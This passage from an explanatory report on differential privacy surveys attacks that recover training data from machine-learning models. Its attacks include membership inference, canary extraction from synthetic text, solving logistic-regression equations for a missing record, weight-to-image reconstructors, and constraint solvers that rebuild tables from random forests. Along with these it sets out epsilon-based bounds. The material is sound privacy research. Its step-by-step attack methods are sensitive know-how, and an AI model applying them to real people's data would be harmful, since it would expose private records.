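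Either the training did not satisfy the stated epsilon, or the attack used information that did not come from the target model. For example, the shadow model may have been trained on the texts used as non-members. The attack could then recognise non-members by the shadow model's low error on them, even if the target model leaked nothing.

The weaker attack avoids this problem and is more realistic, since anyone can download the public model. At an epsilon of 8, it did little better than guessing, but this is an average, and a few passages could still be badly exposed.

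The benchmark also measured the exposure of planted ten-token strings, called canaries, on a scale where chance averages 1.44 and the maximum is 8. Without DP, average exposure was above 7 for some combinations of method and canary. At an epsilon of 8, the averages were between about 1.2 and 2.1, so the models leaked almost nothing about the strings. It is hard to explain why, with full fine-tuning on similar text, the average exposure of random strings was 3.74 at an epsilon of 0.1 but only 1.56 at 8, since the smaller epsilon should protect them better.

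Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the hospital example in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*. They turned about 100,000 US hospital records into short written descriptions, planted secret codes in some of them, and fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion weights. A second network adjusted the clipping and noise during training. They report that the resulting models were more accurate than those from earlier private methods and no easier to attack.

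The stated epsilon is doubtful, though, because the paper's privacy formula covers only the noisy gradients. The second network sets the training settings using gradient sizes and errors measured before any noise is added, so private data influences those settings directly.

### Leakage through synthetic text

A hospital might keep its fine-tuned model secret and publish only artificial letters that the model writes. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) showed that such text can still reveal which records the model trained on. It also found that canaries designed for attacks on models work less well when the attacker sees only the text.

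Mitchell and colleagues developed a stronger attack. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails and canaries, without DP, and had it write 100,000 new emails. The attacker fine-tunes a second model on these emails, then checks whether a canary is more likely under this model than under the original public model. A canary can slightly change the choice of words across thousands of emails without appearing in any of them, and training a second model adds up these small changes.

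The table shows the share of canaries that the attack detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Canary | 10 copies in the training data | 3 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Written at temperature 0.8 | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| Written at temperature 2 | 32.7% | 2.4% |
| Real Enron emails | 12.3% | Not tested |
| Random tokens | 2.4% | Not tested |

An earlier attack, which counts pairs of adjacent tokens in the synthetic text, detected no more than about 2% of any kind of canary. The new attack could also complete some canaries from their first 50 tokens. Attacks on the fine-tuned model itself were much more successful, so releasing only synthetic text still gave considerable protection.

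None of these synthetic emails came from a model trained with differential privacy (DP). If the hospital had fine-tuned with DP, the guarantee would also have covered any number of letters the model wrote, because generating text from a trained model is post-processing. With a large epsilon, that guarantee would be weak, so the hospital would still have reason to test the letters before publishing them.

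### A model pretrained with DP

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that it pretrained entirely with DP. Google trained it on the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2, about 13 trillion tokens. The guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. To limit the effect of the noise, Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences, far larger than those in the image experiments.

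Sinha and colleagues tested whether VaultGemma would repeat its training text. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens in the sample. A continuation counted as memorised if it matched exactly or differed by no more than 10%. They found no memorised text in VaultGemma, but some in every Gemma model trained without DP.

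The test found no matches in a million samples, so the true match rate for text of this kind is probably below about three in a million. But the test could easily miss a few memorised passages, and it did not measure membership inference.

VaultGemma is much less capable than ordinary models of its size. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B and 6.0% for the larger but much older GPT-2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) used VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model and scored the factual accuracy of texts that the models wrote about science. VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training data rather than from DP.

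### When a secret appears more than once

Under VaultGemma's guarantee, repeated sequences count as separate records. Its training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. A secret on several web pages could appear even more often.

Suppose Anna's phone number appears in $k$ training sequences. Let $p_j$ be the probability that training on $j$ of them produces a model that completes "Call Anna on" with her number. Adding one sequence can raise this probability to at most $e^{\varepsilon}p_j + \delta$. Applying the same limit $k$ times gives

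$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon}p_0 + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

The secret as a whole therefore has an epsilon of $k\varepsilon$ and a delta that grows almost as fast as $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The table uses VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 and assumes that a model trained without any of these sequences would produce the number with probability one in a million.

| Sequences with the number | Epsilon for the number | Delta for the number | Highest probability that the model produces it |
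|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 4 | $9.2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.005% |
| 3 | 6 | $6.9 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10 | $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2.2% |
| 7 | 14 | $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 100% |

The guarantee makes it very unlikely that the model will reveal the number if it appears in one sequence, but allows any probability if it appears in seven. These are upper limits, and the actual probabilities may be far lower.

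Experiments without DP confirm that repetition makes text easier to memorise. In *The Secret Sharer*, a translation model fully memorised a planted sentence that appeared four times in its training data. In Mitchell and colleagues' synthetic-text experiment, increasing the number of copies from three to ten raised detection of temperature-2 canaries from 2.4% to 32.7%.

Deleting duplicate documents before training helps when the copies are identical, but not when a doctor, a specialist and the patient's sister each describe the same diagnosis in their own words. A trainer can measure this risk by planting the same artificial canary several times in the training data. Repeating a real patient's letter instead would make that letter easier to memorise.

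## Can whole training records be rebuilt from a differentially private model?

Attackers have partly rebuilt training records from differentially private models, but the clearest cases involve very small training sets, such as ten images or a table of 100 people. With more data, DP-SGD stopped a similar attack on images at a large epsilon with little loss of accuracy. Some apparent reconstructions are good guesses based on patterns in the population, which DP is not meant to hide.

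### Solving for the missing record

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies the informed adversary, who has the trained model and every training record except one. For simple models such as logistic regression, this attacker can calculate the missing record directly.

Suppose a hospital uses logistic regression to predict tuberculosis from a patient's age and test results. Training finds the weights at which the gradients of all the patients add up to zero. A patient's gradient is the model's error, which is the predicted probability $p_i$ minus the true label $y_i$ (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), multiplied by the patient's attributes $x_i$. At the end of training, therefore,

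$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,x_i = 0.$$

These models usually include a constant term, which works like an extra attribute that equals 1 for everyone, so the errors themselves must also add up to zero.

The attacker computes these sums for the patients they know. If the known errors add up to −0.8, the missing patient's error must be 0.8. If the known errors multiplied by age add up to −48, the missing patient must contribute 48, so their age is 48/0.8, or 60. The attacker can find every other attribute the same way. They can also tell that the missing patient's label is "healthy", because only healthy patients can have a positive error.

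The method works just as well for a record with thousands of attributes, such as the pixels of an X-ray. But it relies on the sums cancelling exactly, which noise in the published weights prevents. If noise changed the first sum from −0.8 to −0.3, the attacker would calculate an age of 160.

### Turning a network's weights into an image

Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network, the reconstructor, to do the calculation:

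1. Add a substitute image to the known training records and train a shadow model on the result.
2. Repeat this with many different substitutes, keeping each model's weights together with the image that produced them.
3. Train the reconstructor to output the image when given the weights.
4. Give it the weights of the real model.

They tested the attack on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their benchmark was an "oracle" that picks the image most similar to the missing one from those the attacker already has. This is a demanding standard because a real attacker cannot see the missing image. When the networks were trained without DP, the attack produced high-fidelity reconstructions.

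The attack also fails unless the attacker knows the random starting weights that the trainer used. Different starting weights can change the finished network far more than one image does, which hides the image's effect.

Noise from DP-SGD has a similar effect. Balle and colleagues found that, with a delta of $10^{-5}$, DP-SGD stopped the attack even at a large epsilon, with very little loss of accuracy. This matches the earlier results for membership inference and planted secrets. But the attacker in this test saw only the final weights, and one who sees the gradients from every training step can do better.

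### Networks trained on ten images

A more realistic attacker doesn't know the other training records. In *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, Maciazek and Allison (2025) gave their attacker the finished weights, the training procedure, the number of training images and a large collection of similar images. The attacker didn't know any of the training images or the starting weights.

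The target networks were pretrained on one task and then given new final layers, trained on only 10 to 40 private images. Training only these layers on so few images is fast, so the attacker could train 2.56 million shadow models. As before, the attacker trained a reconstructor to turn weights into images.

A reconstruction counted as a success if it was closer to some training image than a typical image is to its nearest neighbour in the dataset. This can happen by chance. Suppose an attacker always submits the same picture, and it is close enough to 1% of all images to count as a match. It would match at least one of 10 training images about 10% of the time, and at least one of 400 about 98% of the time. Maciazek and Allison therefore also measured the false positive rate, which is how often a reconstruction matched images from a training set that the model had never seen.

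The table shows the success rate without DP when the false positive rate is 1%.

| Private images | 10 training images | 40 training images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| CelebA (faces) | 38.5% | 4.3% |

With ten training images, the digit and object classifiers have one image per class, and the face classifier has one photograph of the person it learns to recognise. The weights for each of these classes therefore depend heavily on a single picture. With 40 images, there are four per class, and the reconstructor is more likely to produce a generic member of the class.

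The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker's images showed different objects from the model's training images. A reconstructor trained on CIFAR-100 matched a CIFAR-10 training image 17.1% of the time, with a false positive rate of 4.4%.

Maciazek and Allison then trained the digit and object classifiers with DP-SGD. They considered a network protected if the success rate was at most 1.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. At that level, the reconstructions had lost most of their detail.

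| Private images | Number of images | Largest epsilon that stopped the attack | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 7.2 | Over 30 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 15.5 | Over 30 points |
| MNIST | 40 | 6.0 | Just over 10 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 41.8 | Just over 10 points |

DP-SGD has to add enough noise to hide one example's gradient, regardless of how many examples there are. The combined gradient of thousands of images can be larger than that noise, but ten images are too few.

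The privacy guarantees are also weaker than these epsilons suggest, because the experiments used a delta of $N^{-1.1}$ for $N$ training images. For ten images, delta is about 0.08. An algorithm that independently published each image in full with probability 0.08 would satisfy the guarantee, yet it would expose at least one of the ten 56% of the time. If the trade-off curve is Gaussian, an epsilon of 7.2 at this delta corresponds to an epsilon of about 15 at a delta of $10^{-5}$.

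The result matters most to a hospital that adapts a public network to a rare disease using a handful of X-rays. It provides little evidence about networks trained on thousands of images, since the attack was already much weaker with 40.

### Rebuilding a table from a random forest

In *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025) attacked random forests, which are collections of decision trees and a popular model for tabular data. Each tree sorts a record through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a person is under 25, until the record reaches an endpoint called a leaf. The leaf stores how many training records of each class ended up there. To make a prediction, the forest turns the counts in the matching leaf of each tree into probabilities and averages them.

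In the study's private forests, the algorithm picks the questions at random, without using the data, so only the counts need noise. Each person adds one to a single count in every tree. With $T$ trees, each tree gets an epsilon of $\varepsilon/T$, and every count receives noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $T/\varepsilon$. The algorithm drops the fractional part of the noise, so any noise between $-1$ and $1$ leaves the count exact.

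The attacker knows the questions, the noisy counts, epsilon and the number of training records. They give the problem to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of rules. The unknown values are the attributes and class of every training record, and the rules are:

- Each record reaches exactly one leaf in every tree and has the attributes that this leaf requires.
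- The true count in each leaf equals the number of reconstructed records that reach it.
- The true counts in each tree add up to the number of training records.

The rules help remove noise. If a tree's published counts add up to 104 but the forest was trained on 100 records, the noise must have added four in total. Different trees also divide the same records differently, so a table that fits one tree may not fit another.

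Many tables still satisfy all the rules. The solver looks for the one that makes the published counts most likely:

$$\max \sum_{\text{counts}} \ln \Pr[\text{noise} = \text{published count} - \text{reconstructed count}].$$

This is close to choosing the table whose counts differ least in total from the published ones, because large Laplace noise is exponentially less likely than small noise.

Gorgé and colleagues tested the attack on records of criminal defendants (COMPAS, 15 yes-or-no attributes), US census respondents (20) and Taiwanese credit card customers (22). They trained each forest on 100 records and gave the solver up to two hours. They then paired the reconstructed records with the real ones to minimize the total number of differences. The error is the share of attributes that still differed.

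The table shows the average error for forests of ten trees, each up to five questions deep. The second column, calculated from the noise distribution, gives the share of counts that the noise left unchanged.

| Epsilon | Exact counts | COMPAS | Census | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 39% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 63% | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
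| 30 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Random guessing | – | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

At an epsilon of 30, the attack got fewer than one of the 15 COMPAS attributes wrong per person on average. At an epsilon of 0.1, it did worse than random guessing on all three datasets.

Adding trees helps the attacker up to a point. On COMPAS at an epsilon of 5, the error fell from 0.18 with one tree to 0.07 with ten, then rose to 0.25 with 30. Each extra tree gives the attacker more information about the same people, but it also leaves a smaller share of epsilon for each tree, so each needs more noise. The rise in error may partly be due to the solver, because larger forests are harder to solve. In some cases it found no valid table within two hours, so a faster solver might do better.

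The attacker does not always need to know the number of training records. Without this number, the COMPAS error for ten trees was 0.09 at an epsilon of 5, only slightly worse than with it. At an epsilon of 1, the error was 0.20, almost the same as random guessing.

### Why random guessing is a weak baseline

Gorgé and colleagues conclude that the only forests fully resistant to their attack predicted no better than a model that always gives the same answer. But in their detailed results, a few forests with one, 20 or 30 trees predicted better than that and still gave the attacker no advantage over random guessing. These comparisons also use accuracy on the training records, which may not reflect how well the forests would predict for new people.

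The bigger problem is that "resistant" is defined against a random baseline that uses the number of records and their attributes, but not how common each attribute value is. If 80% of defendants are men, then before any pairing of records, a random guess at a defendant's sex is wrong half the time, while an attacker who always guesses "man" is wrong only 20% of the time. The forest's counts can reveal that most defendants are men without revealing anything about a particular defendant.

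A forest that predicts better than a constant answer has usually learned some pattern in the population, and an attacker who learns the same pattern should be able to beat random guessing. The link between useful forests and successful attacks therefore comes partly from measuring attacks against random guessing.

A fairer test would also compare the reconstructed table with the records of 100 other people from the same population. If the table matched those records as closely as the training records, the attacker would have recovered general patterns in the population rather than the training records themselves. The 2025 version of the paper does not include this comparison.

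The attack probably did recover real records at an epsilon of 30, since 95% of the counts were exact and the attack on forests without DP is known to recover most of the training data. The results at an epsilon of 1 are much less clear, because only about one count in ten was exact and the COMPAS error fell only from 0.21 to 0.16, a drop that an attacker might achieve from population patterns alone.

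The training sets were also very small. A tree with five levels of questions has up to 32 leaves, so 100 people average only about three per leaf. The experiments do not show how much the attack would recover from a forest trained on 100,000 people.

### Memorised records and good guesses

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, a survey with new experiments, compared how well attacks on synthetic tables work on training records and on other people's records. A hospital might publish a synthetic table of artificial patients in place of its real one. The attacker sees this table, already knows a few facts about a real person, such as their age, sex and education, and tries to fill in the rest of that person's record. This is easier than rebuilding a record from nothing.

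In the simplest attacks, the attacker trains a model on the synthetic table to predict income from age, sex and education, then applies it to the real person. The survey tested 14 attacks on 13 methods of producing such tables, six of which use DP.

The score for guessing an attribute gives more weight to correct guesses of rare values. An attacker who guesses every value correctly scores 100. One who always guesses the most common value scores 100 divided by the number of possible values, which is 50 for a yes-or-no attribute.

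The next table shows the results for MST, which counts how often values and pairs of values occur, adds noise, and generates records that fit the noisy counts. The data were 10,000 US census records, and the attacker knew six facts about each person. Always guessing the most common value scored 10.3.

| Epsilon | Score of a random forest attack on MST |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 22.1 |
| 10 | 24.1 |
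| 100 | 25.1 |
| 1,000 | 25.4 |

Risk rose until epsilon reached about 10, then nearly leveled off. The other five DP methods followed a similar pattern. Raising epsilon from 0.1 to 10 increased the average score across three attacks by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the method. Raising epsilon from 10 to 1,000 changed it by between −0.9 and 3.4 points.

Golob and colleagues attribute the plateau to limits on what the methods can represent. MST keeps only some of the relations between attributes, so even with no noise its table would omit most of the detail that makes a person's record unique. The attacker's prior knowledge mattered much more than a very large epsilon. Averaged over all the methods, knowing six facts about a person instead of three raised the random forest attack's score from 12.5 to 28.0.

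To separate memorisation from inference, they ran the same attacks on people whose records were in the original table and on people from the same population whose records were not. If an attack does equally well on both groups, it would probably have inferred a person's attributes just as well without that person's data. They credit the idea to Cohen and colleagues, who count a reconstruction as genuine only if a process without access to the target could not have produced it.

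The original table in this test covered 1,000 people, and the attacker knew everything about each person except whether their income was high or low. An attacker who only guessed would score 50.

| Method | People in the data | Other people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression (removes rare records, publishes the rest) | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion model, no DP) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
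| Synthpop (statistical model, no DP) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST, epsilon of 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
| MST, epsilon of 10 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 1.0 |
| MST, epsilon of 1,000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |

An attacker with the Synthpop table can guess incomes fairly well, but can do almost as well for people who were never in the data. TabDDPM exposes those people to the same degree, and also reveals more about the people it trained on. For the DP methods, the gap between people in the training data and people outside it was never clearly different from zero, even at an epsilon of 1,000. Most of the successful guesses therefore came from patterns in the population.

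An insurer could still use such guesses to charge a patient more, but they aren't evidence that DP failed, because DP limits only what a person's own record reveals.

The small gaps at an epsilon of 1,000 do not show that it is safe in general. The six DP methods tested all produce simplified summaries of the data. The survey did not include synthetic tables from neural networks trained with DP-SGD, which might store much more about individuals. Golob and colleagues cite evidence that membership attacks on MST and one other DP method keep improving up to an epsilon of 1,000. They suggest a membership attack needs only one bit of information about a person, while reconstruction needs many attributes at once.

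The gap is also an average, so a synthetic table that fully revealed the incomes of 10 of the 1,000 people would raise it by only about 0.4 points, too little for this test to detect.

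## How large must epsilon be before reconstruction becomes possible?

How large epsilon must be depends on how much the attacker still has to find out. Pure DP guarantees almost no protection for a yes-or-no diagnosis by an epsilon of 4, and none for a four-digit code by about 9. Reconstructing a detailed photograph takes much more information, which can require an epsilon in the hundreds or thousands.

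### The chance of a correct guess

An attacker can sometimes guess a record correctly without any model. Reconstruction robustness, a measure that Balle and colleagues introduced along with their attacks, therefore compares two probabilities. The first, $\kappa$, is the best chance of guessing the record to within a stated error from prior knowledge alone. The second, $\gamma$, is the best chance for an informed adversary who also sees the algorithm's output. Under pure DP,

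$$\gamma \le e^{\varepsilon}\kappa.$$

If the hospital had trained without the patient's record, the model would contain nothing specific to that patient, and no attack could succeed with probability above $\kappa$. Adding the record multiplies the probability of any outcome, including a successful attack, by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

The table applies this limit to three secrets. It assumes that half of all patients have the diagnosis and that every code is equally likely.

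| Secret | Chance without the model | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 4 | Limit at ε = 8 | Limit at ε = 10 | Epsilon at which the limit reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no diagnosis | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.7 |
| Four-digit code | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 30% | 100% | 9.2 |
| One-in-a-million value | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.005% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 13.8 |

The last column is $\ln(1/\kappa)$, so each extra random digit adds about 2.3 to the epsilon at which a secret is still protected. Applying the same argument to the attack's failures gives a slightly tighter limit for the diagnosis, $1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\kappa)$, which is 82% at an epsilon of 1 and 99.98% at 8.

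The limit is higher when the attacker's best guess is more likely to be right. If one person in ten chose the code 1234, $\kappa$ would be 10% and the limit would reach 100% at an epsilon of 2.3. Accepting approximate answers also raises $\kappa$. If a patient's age is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, an exact guess is right 1% of the time, but a guess of 50 is within five years 11% of the time. Accepting answers within five years therefore lowers the epsilon at which the limit reaches 100% from 4.6 to 2.2.

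### Limits for DP-SGD

These limits describe the worst algorithm with a given epsilon. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) instead calculate a limit from the noise, sampling rate and number of steps. They assume an informed adversary who sees the noisy gradient at every step.

They compare the gradients that training could produce with and without the target. The limit on reconstruction is the highest probability, with the target included, of any set of outputs that has total probability $\kappa$ without it. To estimate this limit, they simulate a million training runs without the target, keep the fraction $\kappa$ of outputs that most strongly indicate the target's presence, and calculate the probability of those outputs with the target included.

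If every batch contains all the data, the result is the Gaussian trade-off curve with $\kappa$ in place of the false positive rate:

$$\gamma \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa)+\mu\right).$$

An epsilon of 8 with a delta of $10^{-5}$ corresponds to a $\mu$ of 1.67. This lowers the limit on the attacker's chance of recovering the four-digit code from 30% to 2%, and the one-in-a-million value from 0.3% to 0.1%. The limit for the diagnosis is still 95%. To have an even chance of recovery, the attacker would need an epsilon of about 22 for the code and about 31 for the one-in-a-million value.

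### An attack that nearly reaches the limit

To test their bound, Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker a shortlist of images, one of which was the target. At each training step, the attacker subtracted the gradients of the known records, leaving the target's gradient plus noise. The attacker then calculated the gradient each shortlisted image would have produced and measured how well it aligned with the remainder. The attacker chose the image with the highest total alignment over all steps, because noise can hide the match at any one step but partly cancels over many.

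The attack targeted a pretrained network whose last layer had been trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker chose from a shortlist of ten images, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The Gaussian formula limits the attacker's success rate to about 16% at an epsilon of 1, 76% at 10 and nearly 100% at 100, and the attack came close to the limit in all three cases. An earlier RDP-based bound by Balle and colleagues allowed a 100% success rate at both 10 and 100.

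The shortlist makes a large difference. An attacker without one can start from random pixels and adjust them until their gradients match the observed ones. This attack began to work well at an epsilon between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Balle and colleagues' attack, which uses only the final weights, did much worse at large epsilons.

The shortlist attack also relies on knowing the other records. When the attacker did not subtract those records' gradients, the attack still worked fairly well with four other records but failed completely with 128.

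### Equal epsilon, unequal protection

Hayes and colleagues also fixed epsilon at 4, delta at $10^{-5}$ and the number of steps at 100, then varied the share of the data in each batch. They adjusted the noise each time to keep epsilon the same. With a shortlist of ten, the results were:

| Chance that a record enters each batch | Limit on reconstruction | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 20% | about 15% |
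| 99% | about 35% | about 32% |

At a sampling rate of 1%, a record has a 37% chance of never entering a batch during the 100 steps, in which case the attacker can only guess. Because epsilon mostly describes rare outputs, it can stay the same while the typical output becomes less informative.

Raising the clipping limit from 0.1 to 1 also pushed the attack's success further below the bound, because many gradients were then shorter than the limit. The noise is scaled to hide a gradient of the maximum length, so it hides a shorter one better.

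Epsilon can be even less informative when two algorithms add different kinds of noise. Biswas, Dras and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with the directional noise that Faustini and colleagues had tested (*Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning*, 2025). They used RDP to convert both to the same epsilon scale, then trained small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at epsilons up to 173.

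Training with Gaussian noise always gave better accuracy than training with directional noise. At an epsilon of 0.49, the network trained with Gaussian noise classified 86.6% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 33.0% for directional noise. But directional noise always protected better against an attacker who tried to rebuild a batch of 128 images from its noisy gradient.

With the lightest noise tested, the rebuilt digits had a similarity score of 0.244 under Gaussian noise and 0.014 under directional noise, on a scale where 1 means identical. Clipping without noise gave 0.258, so this little Gaussian noise barely helped. (The paper matches this setting to an epsilon of 173 but gives two values for the Gaussian noise, so the true epsilon may be larger.)

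The difference probably comes from how each method sets its noise. Gaussian noise is scaled to hide one image's clipped gradient. The directional method scales the batch's average gradient to a fixed length and adds enough noise to hide a complete reversal of its direction, which one image in a batch of 128 could rarely cause. It therefore disturbs the average gradient much more at the same stated epsilon. This may not be the whole explanation, since Biswas and colleagues report that directional noise also protected better when the two methods were equally accurate.

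The stated epsilons for directional noise also look too low. The calculation multiplies the privacy loss from one batch by three, the number of passes through the data, but each pass contains about 469 batches.

As an alternative to epsilon, Biswas and colleagues propose Bayes' capacity:

$$\int \max_x\, p(y \mid x)\, dy.$$

This formula takes the highest probability density that any input $x$ gives each possible output $y$, then adds these up over all outputs. The result is the largest factor by which seeing the output can multiply an attacker's chance of success. It serves the same purpose as $e^{\varepsilon}$ in this section's first formula, but accounts for how likely each output is. It equals 1 if the output reveals nothing. In experiments with only one attack and two sets of small images, settings with similar capacities had similar reconstruction errors whichever noise they used, while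 settings with equal epsilons did not.

### The dimension threshold

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. An attacker must learn something about most of them to rebuild the image. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) relates the number of values in a record, $d$, to the privacy parameter $\rho$ of zCDP. If the values are sufficiently varied, accurate reconstruction is impossible when $\rho$ is far below $d$. In one kind of private linear regression, it becomes feasible when $\rho$ is far above $d$.

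The impossibility result covers every algorithm that satisfies $\rho$-zCDP, including DP-SGD, and every attack by an informed adversary. It compares the attacker's average squared error with the average squared length of the record, which is the error of answering zero every time:

$$\frac{\text{attacker's squared error}}{\text{squared error of answering zero}} \ge \frac{1}{2\pi e}\exp\!\left(\frac{2(h-\rho)}{d}\right).$$

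Here $h$ is the differential entropy of the record, a measure of how unpredictable it is, after rescaling so that its average squared length is $d$. The proof has four steps:

1. The zCDP limit on Rényi divergence holds for every order above 1. Letting the order approach 1 shows that the output contains at most $\rho$ nats of information about the record. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)
2. The attacker works from the output and from other records that are independent of the target, so the reconstruction cannot contain more than $\rho$ nats about it either.
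3. Rate-distortion theory, which studies how far data can be compressed for a given loss of quality, gives the least information needed to describe the record with an average squared error of $D$. It is at least $h-\frac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi e D/d)$ nats.
4. This amount cannot exceed $\rho$, which puts a lower limit on $D$.

If the $d$ numbers are independent and normally distributed around zero, the right-hand side of the inequality simplifies to $e^{-2\rho/d}$. An epsilon of 8 with a delta of $10^{-5}$ corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 1.05. For 3,072 such numbers, the attacker can then remove at most about 0.07% of the squared error. Halving the typical error in every number would take a $\rho$ of at least 2,129.

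### How the attack on linear regression works

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues attack output perturbation, in which the trainer finds the best weights for a linear regression and adds Gaussian noise to them before publishing. Training limits the effect of large prediction errors and includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that keeps the weights small.

As in the earlier attack that solved for a missing patient's age, the contributions of all the records (here with the penalty) add up to zero at the best weights $\theta^*$, so the attacker can work out the target's part from the rest:

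$$\sum_{i \ne t} x_i\,\psi(x_i^{\top}\theta^*-y_i) + n\lambda\theta^* = -x_t\,\psi(x_t^{\top}\theta^*-y_t),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the attributes and outcome of record $i$, $t$ is the target, $n$ is the number of records and $\psi$ cuts off large prediction errors. The right-hand side is the target's record multiplied by a single number. The left-hand side therefore points in the direction of the record, or in the opposite direction. If the record is a photograph, the attacker obtains either the photograph or its negative, and can set the contrast from what similar photographs look like.

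Attackers have only the noisy weights, so the direction they calculate is slightly wrong. The noise in each weight is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, but it accumulates over $d$ weights. For suitable training settings and enough records, the squared error relative to the record is at most a constant times $d/\rho$. The attack therefore becomes accurate once $\rho$ is much larger than $d$.

In tests on pictures of elephants and pandas, the error fell at about the same ratio of $\rho$ to $d$ at every resolution tested, from 12 to 12,288 numbers per image. Each setting had only six target images, but the pattern was consistent and also appeared in artificial data.

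The attack is specific to linear regression, and extending it to gradient descent with DP remains future work. However, the threshold fits the earlier results for neural networks fairly well. For a CIFAR-10 image, the threshold is a $\rho$ of 3,072, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 3,450. Hayes and colleagues' attack that uses no shortlist began to work on these images at an epsilon between 1,000 and 10,000. For an MNIST digit, with 784 numbers, the threshold corresponds to an epsilon of about 970, near the top of the range in which the same attack began to work on MNIST.

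### Why real images have a lower threshold

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so an attacker doesn't need to learn each one separately. Suppose every X-ray in a collection were a mixture of the same 100 basic patterns in different amounts. The attacker would need only 100 numbers to rebuild an X-ray, however many pixels it had.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that if the data vary in only $s$ directions, the threshold falls from $d$ to about $s$. The attacker can estimate these directions from the known records and discard the noise in all other directions. The table uses the standard conversion from $\rho$ to epsilon, with a delta of $10^{-5}$.

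| Independent numbers needed to describe the record | Epsilon when ρ equals that number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 31 |
| 100 | 168 |
| 1,000 | 1,215 |
| 3,072 | 3,450 |

Reconstruction starts to become possible at roughly these values. An attacker who accepts less detail can succeed at a smaller epsilon. In tests on CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks, an attack that used only the ten most important patterns needed a much smaller $\rho$, but its error then stopped falling because ten patterns cannot describe a whole picture.

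### Limits measured on real images

The general formula is hard to apply to real photographs because their entropy is unknown. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026), Bourne and Allison estimate this entropy from a sample of images, with a margin for sampling error. They also add up the leakage from each step of DP-SGD to calculate how many bits the training can reveal about one image. These two figures give a lower limit on the attacker's average error.

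They express the limit as a ratio, where 1 means the attacker does no better than always guessing the average image and 0 permits a perfect reconstruction. They measure error in pixels and with LPIPS, which compares features from an image-recognition network and is meant to reflect how similar the images look to people.

The next table shows the results for CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. The network predicted whether the person was male, with 97.1% accuracy without DP.

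| Epsilon | Most bits revealed about one image | Lowest possible error, pixels | Lowest possible error, LPIPS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 95.7% |
| 16 | 5.1 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 96.1% |
| 32 | 13.3 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 96.7% |
| 64 | 33.2 | 0 | 0 | 96.3% |

At an epsilon of 16, no attack can reduce the average pixel error by more than about half, and the network is only one percentage point less accurate than without DP. The limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are similar. For ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, the lower limit on pixel error is 0.45 at an epsilon of 16 and 0 at an epsilon of 32.

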